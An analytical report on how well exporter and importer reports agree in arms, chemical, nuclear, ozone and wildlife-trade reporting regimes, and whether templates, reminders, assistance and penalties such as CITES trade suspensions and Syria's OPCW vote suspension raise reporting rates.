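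The analyst has to ask both governments about the helicopters. B may reply that it is only leasing them and doesn't count leases as imports. A may find that it reported an export licence for helicopters that it never shipped. If neither government answers, the analyst knows only that one of the two records is incomplete or wrong.

The analyst also has to decide how close two numbers must be to count as agreeing and which entries to include in the calculation. These choices can change the match rate a lot.

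### Four studies of the UN Register

SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cross-checked the Register's first returns, which covered 1992. It merged the export and import forms into a list of 192 transfers. For 51 of these, one of the two countries had not filed a return. Among the remaining 141, the two countries' numbers agreed to within 15% for 51 transfers and differed by more for 17. The other 73 appeared in only one country's return, although both had filed.

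*Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman 2019) repeated the comparison 25 years later. Wezeman counted export and import entries separately and treated numbers up to 25% apart as matching. The table also includes two studies from the years between, and leaves out transfers for which only one country filed a return.

| Data for | Number compared | Agreed | Match rate | Numbers could differ by |
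|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 141 transfers | 51 | 36% | 15% |
| 1997 | – | – | About 40% | – |
| 2014 | 50 transfers | 5 | 10% | Nothing |
| 2017, exports | 81 entries | 20 | 25% | 25% |
| 2017, imports | 53 entries | 20 | 38% | 25% |

The 1997 figure comes from *The UN Register of Conventional Arms* (Chalmers and Greene 1999), which described the rate as stuck. The 2014 figure comes from SIPRI (2015), which used early returns and counted only exact matches. In another six of those 50 cases, both countries reported the transfer but gave different numbers. In the remaining 39, only one country reported it.

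Comparing 2017 with 1992 requires merging the export and import entries into a single list, which would have between 81 and 114 transfers, depending on how many of the unmatched entries describe the same deal. The match rate would be between 18% and 25%, compared with 36% in 1992, even though Wezeman's test was more lenient. Agreement has therefore not improved and has probably got worse.

In 1992, NATO members were passing surplus weapons to one another under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks and artillery and had its own inspections. SIPRI found that the United States and Greece reported the same numbers for these transfers, including 72 howitzers. For their other deals, their numbers differed or one side reported nothing. For example, the United States reported sending 492 tanks, and Greece reported receiving 347. Officials probably counted more carefully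 when they knew that inspectors would also count the weapons.

One large deal can distort a match rate based on individual weapons. In 1992 Brazil reported exporting 50,328 rockets to Saudi Arabia, which filed no return. Both sides confirmed 12% of all the weapons reported, or 39% if those rockets are excluded.

### Why arms entries disagree

Some discrepancies arise because equipment is handed over in one year and leaves for the importing country in the next. The United States handed over several F-16 aircraft to Iraq in 2014, but they were not flown there until 2015, which may be why the American return for 2014 left them out. Two missile-armed ships were handed over to Egypt in 2013 and sailed in 2014, and SIPRI did not find them in the return for either year.

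Governments also count different things. The British return for 2014 listed eight Typhoon aircraft for Saudi Arabia, while the manufacturer said it had delivered 11. The British government explained that it reports a yearly average based on licences that last several years. The United States does not count leased or loaned weapons as transfers because it still owns them, but the countries that receive them often report them as imports.

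Joint production is another source of confusion. For 1992, Germany reported exporting 6,462 rockets to Britain, France and Italy, and none of the three reported receiving them. The countries were making the rocket launcher system together, so SIPRI suspected a misunderstanding about what counted as an export.

Some gaps are deliberate. In its return for 2017, Australia entered the number of missiles it had bought from the United States as "Not declared", but the American return reported four. For decades, Sweden has withheld the number of missiles it exports. Costa and Holtom note that it recently explained this practice in public for the first time, to the Arms Trade Treaty's working group.

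Naming the type of weapon makes these differences easier to trace. The United States began naming types in its return for 1997, so analysts could see which weapons each entry described. Still, only 24% of its reported exports that year matched its customers' entries, up from 18% the year before.

Asking about a mismatch can also help to correct it. For 1997, South Africa reported exporting two Impala aircraft to Cameroon, and Cameroon reported importing six. South Africa checked its records, found a mistake and sent the UN a correction. The Register has no procedure for raising such questions, so corrections depend on a government noticing the difference and caring about it.

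Chalmers and Greene thought that discrepancies rarely reflected an intention to mislead. They were more suspicious of perfect agreement, because two governments can agree in advance on what to report. Iran often filed very late, and its returns had always exactly matched those its suppliers had already submitted. Iran may have kept good records, but a buyer can also copy a seller's entry once it is public, and a copied entry does not help confirm the original.

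### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty requires both the exporter and the importer to report if both have joined, which should make their reports easier to match. But reports that follow its rules often can't be compared. One country may report the value of a shipment of rifles and the other the number, both of which the treaty's guidance allows. One may also report what it licensed and the other what arrived.

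Even the reporting year has varied. The first reports were meant to cover 2015. BICC (2016), a German research institute, found that 40 countries used the end of that year as their cut-off date, while Germany used 14 April 2016 and Poland 10 August 2016. A shipment in February 2016 could therefore appear in Germany's first report and in its customer's second.

*ATT Monitor Report 2018* (Dick, Hellendorf and colleagues, 2018) compared the exports and imports that treaty members reported for 2016 and identified the main types of discrepancy. Control Arms (2018), which runs the ATT Monitor, also told members about mismatches and noted that some had reported less information under the treaty than to the UN Register.

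About three in ten reports are now confidential, so outsiders can match even fewer exporters' reports with importers'. Other member governments could compare the confidential reports with their own records, but the treaty does not require anyone to.

### Chemical transfers

The OPCW compares the declarations itself and publishes the totals. States declare their trade in Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals as a yearly total for each chemical and partner country, so one "transfer" in these figures can combine many shipments.

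| Year of trade | Transfers between members | Above the declaration threshold | With discrepancies | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 (71%) | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 (70%) | 89 |

The thresholds for declaring trade generally follow those for declaring plants, such as 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. Transfers below the thresholds make up about half of the total, and the OPCW leaves them out of the count because states do not have to declare them. There were 25 fewer discrepancies in the second year than in the first, but the number of transfers also fell, so the discrepancy rate barely changed.

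The OPCW works with the states concerned to resolve the discrepancies, and its member states discussed the problem in consultations in 2024. The OPCW does not report what share of the discrepancies it resolved, how large they were or what caused them. A 70% discrepancy rate could mean that large amounts of chemicals are unaccounted for, or that many declarations differ by a few tonnes.

The exporting and importing states can easily report different figures in good faith because of how they collect the data. Many national authorities rely on customs records, and one customs code can cover several chemicals. For a mixture, one company may declare the total weight and the other only the weight of the scheduled chemical.

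A single shipment can produce two discrepancies if it passes through a third country. Suppose a company in country A sends 100 tonnes to country C through a port in country B. If A names B as the destination and C names A as the origin, B declares no import to match A's export, and A declares no export to C to match C's import.

Shipments at the end of the year can also cause discrepancies. If A sends C 100 tonnes in June 2023 and another 60 tonnes in December that arrive in January, A declares 160 tonnes for 2023 and C declares 100. The following year, C's total is 60 tonnes higher than A's. The OPCW then has two discrepancies to follow up, even though nothing was lost or hidden.

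Reports on transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include the nerve agents, agree far more often. Both governments normally have to notify the OPCW of each shipment at least 30 days in advance and declare it again after the end of the year. According to the OPCW, both sides declared nine of the ten transfers in 2022 and 28 of the 29 in 2023. In each year, only the receiving state declared the remaining transfer.

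This test is easier than the one for the other chemicals, because two governments can both declare a shipment and still give different amounts. Schedule 1 shipments are also few, and the laboratories that handle them know the rules apply. Still, the secretariat and the legal duty are the same for all these chemicals, so the advance notice of each Schedule 1 shipment is probably one reason the record is better.

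### Nuclear shipments and receipts

The IAEA matches the batches of nuclear material that sending and receiving states report, a step that safeguards officials call transit matching. The sending state's monthly report lists each batch that left, with its name, weight and destination. The receiving state's report lists each batch that arrived and where it came from. For larger shipments, such as more than a kilogram of plutonium, both states must also notify the IAEA, so that inspectors can check the material before it leaves or when it is unpacked.

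A shipment can remain unmatched for weeks even when nothing is wrong. If a batch leaves on 28 June and arrives by sea on 5 August, the sender's report is due by 30 July and the receiver's by 30 September. For up to two months, the IAEA may have a record of the shipment but not of its arrival.

Once both records are available, their weights can be compared. Suppose the sender reports 50.00 kg of uranium and the receiving plant measures 49.95 kg. The receiver normally enters the sender's figure, then records the 0.05 kg discrepancy as a separate adjustment called a shipper/receiver difference. As with a plant's material balance, one small difference is probably measurement error, but a long series in the same direction needs an explanation.

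Batch names make it much easier to match exporters' and importers' reports for nuclear material than for tanks or chemicals, though a receiver sometimes has to rename a batch. The five NPT-recognised nuclear-weapon states are outside the comprehensive safeguards agreements and report their exports and imports largely under voluntary undertakings. The IAEA does not appear to publish the number of unmatched shipments, so outsiders cannot tell whether batch names lead to better agreement between reports.

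### The three kinds of system compared

| System | Unique identifier | Must both sides report? | Who follows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register | None; the weapon type is optional | No | No one; governments may correct their returns |
| Arms Trade Treaty | None | Yes, if both are members | No one |
| Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals | None; yearly totals | Yes, above the threshold | OPCW |
| Schedule 1 chemicals | None, but a separate notice for each shipment | Yes | OPCW |
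| Nuclear material | Batch name | Yes, if both have comprehensive agreements | IAEA |

A legal duty to report and an active secretariat are evidently not enough to make reports agree, because most of the larger chemical transfers are subject to both and still show a discrepancy. The OPCW receives yearly totals, so when two of them differ by, say, 60 tonnes, it has to ask both governments to go back through a year of invoices. If governments listed each shipment under its own number, the OPCW could compare the two lists and see at once which shipment was missing.

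### What matching cannot find

A weapon that never crosses a border does not appear in export or import figures. SIPRI pointed out that India's report for 2014 left out a substantial number of tanks and combat aircraft that Indian factories had built under licence or assembled from Russian kits. India did not report purchases from its own industry, so there was no second record to check.

Comparing reports also can't reveal a transfer that both sides leave out. In mid-2017 it was announced that Russia had delivered at least four tanks to Belarus, which used them in an exercise a few months later. Both countries filed returns for 2017 but neither listed the tanks, and the omission came to light only because the delivery was public. Wezeman suggests that governments might sometimes agree to omit a transfer, although a mistake is also possible.

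The nuclear system had a more serious case in 1991, when Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China. Iran's safeguards agreement required it to report the import, but it did not. China had not yet joined the NPT and did not report the export either. There were therefore no reports to compare, and Iran acknowledged the import only in 2003.

Some buyers have no way to report. Taiwan was the world's largest importer of major weapons in 1997, by SIPRI's estimate, but it is not a UN member and the UN does not ask it to report. The United States listed its sales to Taiwan in a footnote to its report, and China stopped reporting to the Register in protest. France, which had sold Taiwan frigates and combat aircraft, left them out of its report.

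## Have templates, reminders and assistance raised reporting rates?

Secretariats have tried to get more reports by shortening forms, sending reminders, training officials and moving the paperwork online. No published study of these measures appears to have a control group, so most of the evidence comes from comparing reporting before and after each measure. The clearest gain came from letting Arms Trade Treaty members forward their treaty reports to the UN Register. Forwarded reports now make up more than half of the Register's returns, although some of those states would have reported anyway. Most other measures made no visible difference or only a temporary one.

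### Workshops and easier nil returns

In 2000 a group of experts reviewing the UN Register recommended regional workshops and a simplified form for nil returns. The number of returns, which had been roughly 90 to 100 a year in the mid-1990s, then rose to more than 120 around 2002, and by 2007 more than half were nil. These changes are consistent with the two measures having worked, but the measures began at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

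The regional figures are less encouraging. The table uses data from the United Nations experts' report of 2016.

| Region | Workshops, 2001–2009 | Most returns in a year | Average, 2008–2011 | Average, 2012–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5 | 17 (2001 and 2003) | 5 | 1 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 4 | – | 19 | 10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 26 (2002) | – | 8 |

Africa had the most workshops and the fewest returns, but the UN had good reason to hold workshops where reporting was weakest, so this doesn't mean they failed. However, African reporting first reached its peak in 2001, before most of the workshops took place, and any gains had disappeared by 2015. Seven years after the last workshop, the 2016 experts considered a proposal to study the workshops' effects.

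The simplified form did not sustain reporting either. It had been available for years when nil returns fell from about 60 in 2007 to about 14 in 2015. A short form saves an official some time, but it does not help if nobody in the ministry remembers that a return is due.

The 2016 experts therefore proposed a "rolling" nil return. A state with no plans to trade in the Register's weapons could say so once, and UNODA would count it as a participant for up to three years. According to UNODA, the 2022 experts recommended bringing the forms for this into use, which suggests that little had happened in six years. The UN General Assembly then invited states to send rolling nil returns "if appropriate". UNODA does not appear to publish how many have done so.

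Rolling returns would raise the reporting rate even if officials filed no more forms than before. Suppose 30 states never trade major weapons, and each remembers to file one year in three. With annual returns, UNODA counts about ten of them each year. If each return covered three years, UNODA could count all 30.

A rolling nil return would also provide weaker information, because it only gives the government's plans, while an annual one records that no weapons crossed the border last year. UNODA would ask each year whether anything had changed, but a state that ignored the question would still count as having reported.

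### Templates and online forms

The Arms Trade Treaty has had two standard forms for annual reports, introduced in 2016 and 2021. In the two years after the first, the reporting rate as of the annual conference fell from 72% to 54%. The form is unlikely to be the cause, because the number of states that had to report rose from 61 to 89 over the same period. After the second form, the rate rose from 54% for 2020 to 57% for 2021, a gain of about six reports. The form may not explain that gain, because five more states had to report and ministries were also recovering from the pandemic.

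States do use the forms. Nijs shows that 55 of the 70 reports for 2025 were on the 2021 template and four were on the old one. Three states sent the UN Register's form, two used another format, and six filed through the treaty's online tool.

Fewer than half as many states used the online tool for their 2024 reports as for their 2018 reports. States submitted 13 of the 71 reports for 2018 through it (18%), and 6 of the 77 for 2024 (8%). Total reports rose slightly over those years, so the states that gave up the tool probably switched to documents rather than stopped reporting.

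In a survey described by the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, states mostly blamed a lack of awareness or training, and a preference for a Word or PDF file they could edit offline. That preference makes sense if several ministries have to fill in parts of the same report. At least half of the respondents wanted fields pre-filled from the previous year's report and automatic error checks. Nearly all wanted an Excel template.

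Only 20 states had answered the survey when the secretariat presented the results. Governments that never report are probably less likely to answer, so the survey is a better guide to what states that already report would find convenient than to what would get others to start.

The UN Register's online tool had a similarly modest effect. UNODA launched it in May 2012, the year with the fewest returns (52) in the 2016 experts' count. Returns rose to 69 the next year, then fell to 54 by 2015. By 2016, 46 states had used the tool, although it was available only in English.

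### Forwarding a report to the UN

The 2021 template has a box that lets UNODA reuse a treaty report for the Register. Nijs gives figures for both systems as of late August 2026.

| Reports for | Treaty reports received | Forwarded to the UN | Share forwarded | All Register returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | 31 | 39% | 65 |
| 2022 | 80 | 35 | 44% | 79 |
| 2023 | 81 | 41 | 51% | 72 |
| 2024 | 78 | 41 | 53% | 76 |
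| 2025 | 70 | 41 | 59% | 72 |

The share of treaty reports forwarded has risen every year, but the number forwarded has not changed since the reports for 2023. The rise from 51% to 59% is entirely due to a fall in the total number of treaty reports, and some reports for 2025 are still to come. If the total for 2025 reaches 80 and none of the late states ticks the box to have its report forwarded, the share will fall back to 51%.

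The chair of the Register's latest expert group credited the option with a substantial increase in returns, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP11* (2025). She is probably right, though the increase is smaller than 41 because some of these states would have sent the UN a return anyway. Between the 2021 and 2025 reports, forwarded returns rose by ten, but other returns fell from 34 to 31, so the total rose by only seven.

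A comparison over a longer period gives a somewhat larger effect. The Register received 54 returns in 2015 and has 72 for the latest year. If nothing else had changed, the option would have added about 18 returns, and the other 23 forwarded reports would have replaced returns that states used to send directly. The estimate is rough because much else changed in those ten years.

The option's first year also shows that early counts can be misleading. In August 2022, UNIDIR counted 40 returns and warned that this would be the lowest number in the Register's history if it did not change. The total for that year is now 65. The count of forwarded reports has also risen, from 18 to 31.

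Forwarding probably worked better than the other measures because it removed a task. A state that has already compiled its treaty report only has to tick the box. The option can therefore do little for governments that do not compile one.

### Training and money

Those governments can apply to the treaty's Voluntary Trust Fund, which pays for projects, and the European Union finances a support project for them. The ATT Secretariat (2026) reminds states of coming deadlines and prepared an online course on annual reporting for release in September 2026. Seven "regional reporting champions", including Benin, Jamaica and Japan, have agreed to let neighbours contact their reporting officials. Under a Trust Fund project, Cameroon published a manual on compiling its report.

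The most favourable evidence for templates, reminders and assistance is that the reporting rate for 2024 was 68% on 19 March 2026, while the rate for 2023 was 63% at about the same stage, on 28 February 2025. The difference is about six reports, and assistance may have produced some of them. But the improvement did not continue, and by the August 2026 conference the rate for the newest reports was 61%, three points lower than at the same stage a year earlier.

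A few cases suggest that assistance may have helped. By February 2025 the secretariat had held workshops in the Bahamas for Caribbean states and in Namibia for southern African ones. Between March and August 2026 the Bahamas sent four overdue reports and the Seychelles, which belongs to the southern African regional bloc, sent five. But Grenada and three other Caribbean islands still owed ten reports each in October 2025, at least seven months after the Caribbean workshop. Guatemala cleared its backlog around that time, but the working group does not connect this with any assistance in its account.

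One delegation told the working group that assistance does not always lead to reports straight away. It may instead reveal that a country has no system for collecting the data, or that its ministries do not cooperate. If so, the benefits could take years to appear, and a count taken soon after a workshop would miss them. But someone could defend a programme that never works in the same way, so assistance must eventually be judged by whether countries submit reports.

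### The decision on late chemical declarations

In November 2007 the OPCW's Executive Council asked all members to submit their declarations on time and to warn the secretariat early if they expected difficulties. The secretariat now writes to all members each January. In 2024 it also raised the 2007 decision at nine events, including regional meetings, training courses and a workshop for Portuguese-speaking countries.

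The OPCW publishes annual figures since 1997 on how many states were late in declaring their past activities. These allow a better before-and-after comparison than any of the arms data. The table groups the figures into six-year periods. They cover declarations received by the end of the year they were due, excluding nil declarations.

| Year of activities | Late states, yearly average | Range |
|---|---|---|
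| 2001–2006, the last before the decision | 36 | 26–48 |
| 2007–2012, the first after it | 40 | 34–47 |
| 2013–2018 | 16 | 8–22 |
| 2019–2024 | 20 | 15–28 |

The decision had no visible effect for six years. In the first round after it, in spring 2008, 47 states were late, one fewer than the record. The number of late states then fell suddenly, from 39 for 2012 to 22 for 2013. Comparing only the first and third rows would make it look as if the decision had cut lateness by more than half.

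Reminders may need time to change habits, but a slow change would not normally produce a fall of 17 in a single year. Other things happened in 2013. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) explains that members agreed that year on new criteria for monitoring national laws, which helped the organisation tailor its advice to each country. Better laws can give a national authority the power to demand data from companies, though parliaments rarely pass them within months. Syria's accession and the OPCW's Nobel Peace Prize also brought the convention unusual attention that autumn.

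A change in how the OPCW counts declarations could also produce a sudden fall. It counted South Korea as on time for 2022 because the country declared its Schedule 1 facilities in March 2023, although the rest of the declaration came 11 days after the deadline. It is unclear whether the OPCW has always counted partial declarations as on time.

The pandemic then undid part of the improvement. Only eight states were late with their declarations for 2018, but 28 were late with those for 2019, which were due in the first weeks of the lockdowns. Punctuality has since improved but has not returned to its best level, as 20 states were late for both 2023 and 2024.

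Few states have responded to the Council's request for early warnings. OPCW figures show that five states (Denmark, Ireland, Norway, Singapore and Ukraine) gave notice of difficulties for 2022, and all five then missed the deadline. Only one state gave notice for each of the next two years, though at least as many were late. A warning may help the secretariat plan inspections, but it evidently does not make the declaration arrive on time.

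### Direct questions and electronic filing

Besides sending a general reminder, the OPCW queries states that stop declaring. It queried nine states about 2022, eight about 2023 and eight about 2024. This seems more promising than the general reminder, because a government cannot easily assume that the letter is meant for someone else.

The effect of the OPCW's queries is hard to measure because it does not name the states it contacts. It had sent the latest eight queries by the end of May 2025, and seven states declared activities for 2024 between then and March 2026. At most, seven of the eight queries were followed by a declaration. Some of the seven states may not have been queried, and others may have been about to file anyway. A queried state may also have had nothing left to declare.

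Electronic filing has grown without much change in punctuality. The OPCW's Secure Information Exchange system lets states send confidential declarations online. According to OPCW reports, 33 states used it for their 2022 declarations, 41 for 2023 and 43 for 2024. For the same three years, the number of states that declared activities on time was 68, 68 and 69. The system has not failed, since its main purpose is to protect the data, but its record gives no reason to expect that software alone will make states punctual.

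Electronic forms may improve accuracy more than they raise reporting rates. Since 2020, OPCW members have used a separate online platform to report on their national laws. The OPCW says it can now spot inconsistencies more easily, such as a state reporting fewer legal measures than the year before. When it asked about these cases, some states corrected their submissions.

The states with the most to do are also the least likely to answer requests for this information. In 2025, 136 of 193 members replied, the second-highest number ever. Of the 166 that had reported passing a law to carry out the convention, 127 replied (77%), compared with nine of the other 27 (33%). More individual attention may help. In 2024 the OPCW identified four countries that had not drafted a law, and three of them sent updated information the following year.

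### Nuclear and biological reporting

The IAEA trains national officials and sends advisory missions to states that request them. In 2020 it also began giving seven states more intensive help through a programme called COMPASS. Any of these measures could plausibly have made nuclear accounting reports more prompt or more accurate, but outsiders cannot check whether they did because there are no public figures on late or faulty reports.

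The Biological Weapons Convention is closer to the UN Register. Its members have no legal duty to report, but they have agreed since the 1980s to exchange yearly forms about their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. For decades most sent nothing. In 2006 they created a small support unit in Geneva, which reminds governments of the April deadline and helps them with the forms. An electronic filing system followed. Participation has since risen to around half the members or somewhat more.

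That looks better than the Register's record. A permanent office that calls the same officials every year may well achieve more than a temporary series of workshops. But participation seems to have been rising before the unit started work, and interest in biological risks grew for other reasons, including the Covid-19 pandemic.

### What a proper test would take

A secretariat could test whether telephone reminders work by choosing at random which of the states that have not reported to call. The Arms Trade Treaty may have too few such states to give a quick answer. Of the 41 states that had not reported on 2024 by the August 2025 conference, five had done so by the following March. If the secretariat had called 20 of the 41 and the calls had doubled the usual rate, about five of those 20 would have reported, compared with two or three of the other 21. Chance could easily produce a difference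 that small, so the secretariat would have to repeat the experiment for years.

About 120 states a year send no return to the UN Register, so UNODA could learn more from a single round. If it called 60 of them and 12 then sent a return, compared with three of the other 60, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. The test would cost little more than the calls.

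## Do rewards and penalties make states report?

A government can ignore a reminder without consequence, so some treaties pay for the work of reporting or penalize states that break the rules. Nearly every member of the ozone treaty reports, though money explains only part of that. Under the wildlife trade convention, most of the persistent non-reporters threatened with a trade suspension either avoided it or later had it lifted. After Syria lost its votes at the OPCW, there was no visible improvement until its government fell.

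### How ozone reporting works

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For most members it now also limits HFCs, refrigerants that replaced many of those chemicals but strongly warm the climate. All 198 members must report each year how much of these chemicals they made, imported and exported. The secretariat works out each country's consumption (roughly, production plus imports minus exports) and compares it with the country's limit. Reports are due on 30 September, nine months after the year ends, but members encourage one another to file by 30 June.

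The 2024 figures come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/8*, and the 2023 figures come from the Secretariat's text of the previous year's decision.

| Data for | By 30 June | By the deadline | By the annual meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80 (40%) | 163 (82%) | 192 (97%) |
| 2024 | 74 (37%) | 170 (86%) | 194 (98%) |

States filed ozone reports no faster than arms reports at first, but a larger share of them arrived in the following months. By 7 June 2025, 44% of the Arms Trade Treaty reports due for 2024 had arrived, while 37% of ozone reports had arrived by the end of June. By the end of October, 98% of ozone reports were in, whereas only 68% of the arms reports had arrived by the following March.

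The deadline and the annual meeting seem to account for many of the later reports. The 21 October 2025 update of the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025) added data from 70 members. At least 22 of them, including China and the European Union, had filed on the day of the deadline. The update also named the 16 members that had sent nothing. Twelve of those reported in the next ten days, just before the annual meeting. The meeting then adopted a decision naming the other four (Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe) as in breach of their duty to report. Few governments want to appear on such a short list, though some of the twelve would probably have filed anyway.

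Cases like these go to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten member states that examines possible breaches and advises the annual meeting on how to respond. *New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* describes the ozone and wildlife systems as designed to help states comply, with harsher measures, such as suspending a state's rights, kept in reserve.

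The committee did not function for months after the 2025 meeting because members could not agree on an Eastern European candidate. They settled the matter only in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026). The four states that had not reported therefore waited at least eight months for the review the annual meeting had requested.

### How much does the money explain?

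The protocol's Multilateral Fund, set up in 1990, pays developing countries' costs of giving up the controlled chemicals. Members agreed a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). They agreed $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it carried over, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Some of the money has gone towards better national reporting.

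The Fund also gives recipients a reason to keep their data up to date. It usually pays for a phase-out plan in instalments, and a country has to show that it kept within its limits before it gets the next one. This ties money to reporting less directly than a fine for a missing report would. The 2025 decision on reporting states that early data help the Fund's managers, but it contains no threat to withhold money from countries that report late.

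The countries that the Fund pays don't report more reliably than the rich ones, which suggests that the Fund isn't the main reason states report. On 21 October 2025, 134 of the 147 developing countries had reported (91%), as had 48 of the other 51 members (94%). Ten days later, 98% of each group had reported.

The money may still explain why poor countries keep up with rich ones in ozone reporting but not in arms reporting. Grenada had never filed an Arms Trade Treaty report and was under a trade suspension for failing to file wildlife reports. Yet it sent its 2024 ozone data on 4 September, almost four weeks early. So Grenada's government can compile an annual report when an office has the staff and a reason to do it.

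Ozone data are also easier to collect than arms data, and less sensitive. Members agreed in 1997 to license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, so officials can take much of the report from licence records. Few countries have a military reason to hide how much refrigerant they buy. The same amount of funding would therefore probably produce fewer reports on arms.

### Trade suspensions for missing wildlife reports

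CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, requires each member to report its wildlife trade for the previous year by 31 October. A member that misses three reports in a row without an adequate reason risks losing all legal trade in the species the convention covers. The Standing Committee, a smaller group of members, decides whether the state has failed to report. If it has, the secretariat notifies all members, with a recommendation not to authorise any trade with that state in those species.

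The measure is only a recommendation. Scanlon, a former head of the CITES secretariat, points out that the convention itself has no compliance mechanism and does not specify what happens if a state ignores a recommendation. The recommendation has force because other members' officials can refuse the permits.

CITES papers from 2014 to 2025 show at least six suspensions for missing reports, affecting five states.

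| State | Suspension recommended | Still suspended in papers for the meeting of |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia | December 2006 | July 2014 |
| Afghanistan | May 2013 | November 2023 |
| Grenada | March 2016 | February 2025 |
| Djibouti | January 2018 | November 2023 |
| Sao Tome and Principe | May 2022 | February 2025 |
| Somalia, again | January 2024 | February 2025 |

CITES has threatened states with suspension much more often than it has suspended them. IISD reports that in January 2016 the Standing Committee gave 14 states 60 days to file their overdue reports or face suspension. In October 2018 CITES named nine cases to check, including Albania, Iceland and Mauritius. The Solomon Islands was on both lists, so 22 states received a warning. According to CITES, Grenada was the only one of the 22 still under suspension by early 2022.

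This is better evidence than a high overall reporting rate, which can include many states that would have reported anyway. Every state on these lists had apparently missed three reports in a row. But some of the 22 may have satisfied the committee with an explanation instead of a report, and others may have been suspended for a time. The warnings also reminded states to report, and no group of non-reporters got a reminder without a threat, so the effect of the threat can't be separated from the effect of the reminder.

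The effect often wore off. Sao Tome and Principe and Mali were both on the 2016 list. Sao Tome and Principe was suspended from trade in 2022, and CITES named Mali again in the papers for February 2025, as one of seven states that had failed to report for another three years. Somalia's first suspension had ended by 2022, but it was suspended again within two years.

The states that stay suspended are probably those least able to respond or with the least to lose. War has left Somalia and Afghanistan with weak ministries, and the ban may barely affect a small island with little legal wildlife trade.

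The rule also lets a state file only a third of its reports indefinitely without risking suspension. A state that reports on 2022, skips 2023 and 2024, reports on 2025, and continues this pattern never misses three years in a row.

### Syria's lost votes

In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, the first time they had done this to any member. France proposed the measure on behalf of 46 countries. It passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, after investigators had found that Syria's air force used sarin and chlorine in 2017, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The members also acted because Syria's declaration was incomplete. No member had lost its vote for failing to report before, even though Tonga's first industry declaration was by then almost 18 years late.

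Syria could no longer vote in the annual conference or the Executive Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold office in either body, as Security Council Report's *OPCW C-25/DEC.9* summarises. To regain these rights, it had to complete all the steps the Council had demanded in July 2020, above all a full declaration of its remaining chemical weapons and the sites where it made them.

Assad's government did not complete them. It kept delaying talks with the OPCW, and the number of open issues with its declaration hardly changed before the government fell.

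Losing its voting rights was a small penalty for Syria compared with making a full declaration, which would have given investigators evidence against Syrian officers. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic, and Syria had just lost a vote by 87 to 15, so its vote was worth little.

Cooperation improved after Assad fled in December 2024. The new authorities promised that month to dismantle what remained of the programme, and by June 2025 OPCW teams had visited nine sites, according to FDD's *Syria Acts To Adhere to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Syria still had no vote, so the change of government explains the improvement far better than the penalty does, though the new leaders may also have hoped to get their rights back.

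The other members then relaxed their terms. In November 2025, the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Council restore Syria's rights before every step was complete, "taking into account any progress made". Nineteen issues were still open at the end of June 2026. The Council restored the rights on 9 July, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026) from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

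The prospect of a vote may have helped a little in those eight months, when Syria disclosed bombs, rockets and another production plant. But searches that began in 2025 could have led to the same discoveries by then.

Relaxing the terms was reasonable. The new government could not answer every question about its predecessor's programme, and holding it to the 2021 terms would have punished it for lacking records it might never find. But the next state to face a suspension may expect members to accept less than they demand, even though the 2025 decision includes a statement that it sets no precedent.

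### Do penalties encourage invented figures?

A penalty for not reporting could push an official to send whatever figures are at hand. CITES bases suspension on whether a report arrives, so even a hasty one would stop the three-year count. No published study appears to test whether reports filed under threat of suspension are less accurate, though a researcher could compare them with trading partners' reports of the same shipments. States also file hasty reports without such a threat, as when Uzbekistan declared its chemical activities for 2024 before the year had ended.

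The ozone data offer a partial test of whether governments invent their figures, because those that did would presumably choose figures within their limits. For 2024, several governments reported exceeding their limits. Mozambique reported 81% more HFC consumption than its limit allowed, and Uganda reported more than twice its limit. Eritrea reported 169,266 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent against a limit of 169,249, and an official inventing a figure would be unlikely to exceed the limit by 17 tonnes. Albania reported only 148 tonnes less than its limit. That could mean someone adjusted the figure, but import quotas would have the same effect.

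North Korea had even more reason to report false figures. The Fund had approved about $23.6 million to help it comply. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6* lists its 2019 consumption of HCFCs, an older group of refrigerants, as 72.27 tonnes, weighted by damage to the ozone layer, against a limit of 70.2. North Korea kept reporting, and the Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/18* used the country's own figures to find it in breach for 2021. In November 2025 the members suspended its trade in HCFCs with every other member, the first such suspension in the protocol's history. At the same meeting, they only urged the four states that had sent no data to report. A state that reports a breach can therefore lose more than one that sends nothing, at least for a while.

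States also have a reason to overstate some figures. For many developing countries, the HFC limit depends on average consumption in 2020–2022, so reporting an extra 30,000 tonnes for one of those years would raise the baseline by 10,000 tonnes. Bosnia and Herzegovina exceeded its 2024 limit by 1.4% and has asked for a baseline revision that would put it back in compliance. Such requests can be honest, since the pandemic depressed imports in some countries during those years, but the secretariat needs invoices or customs records to check them.

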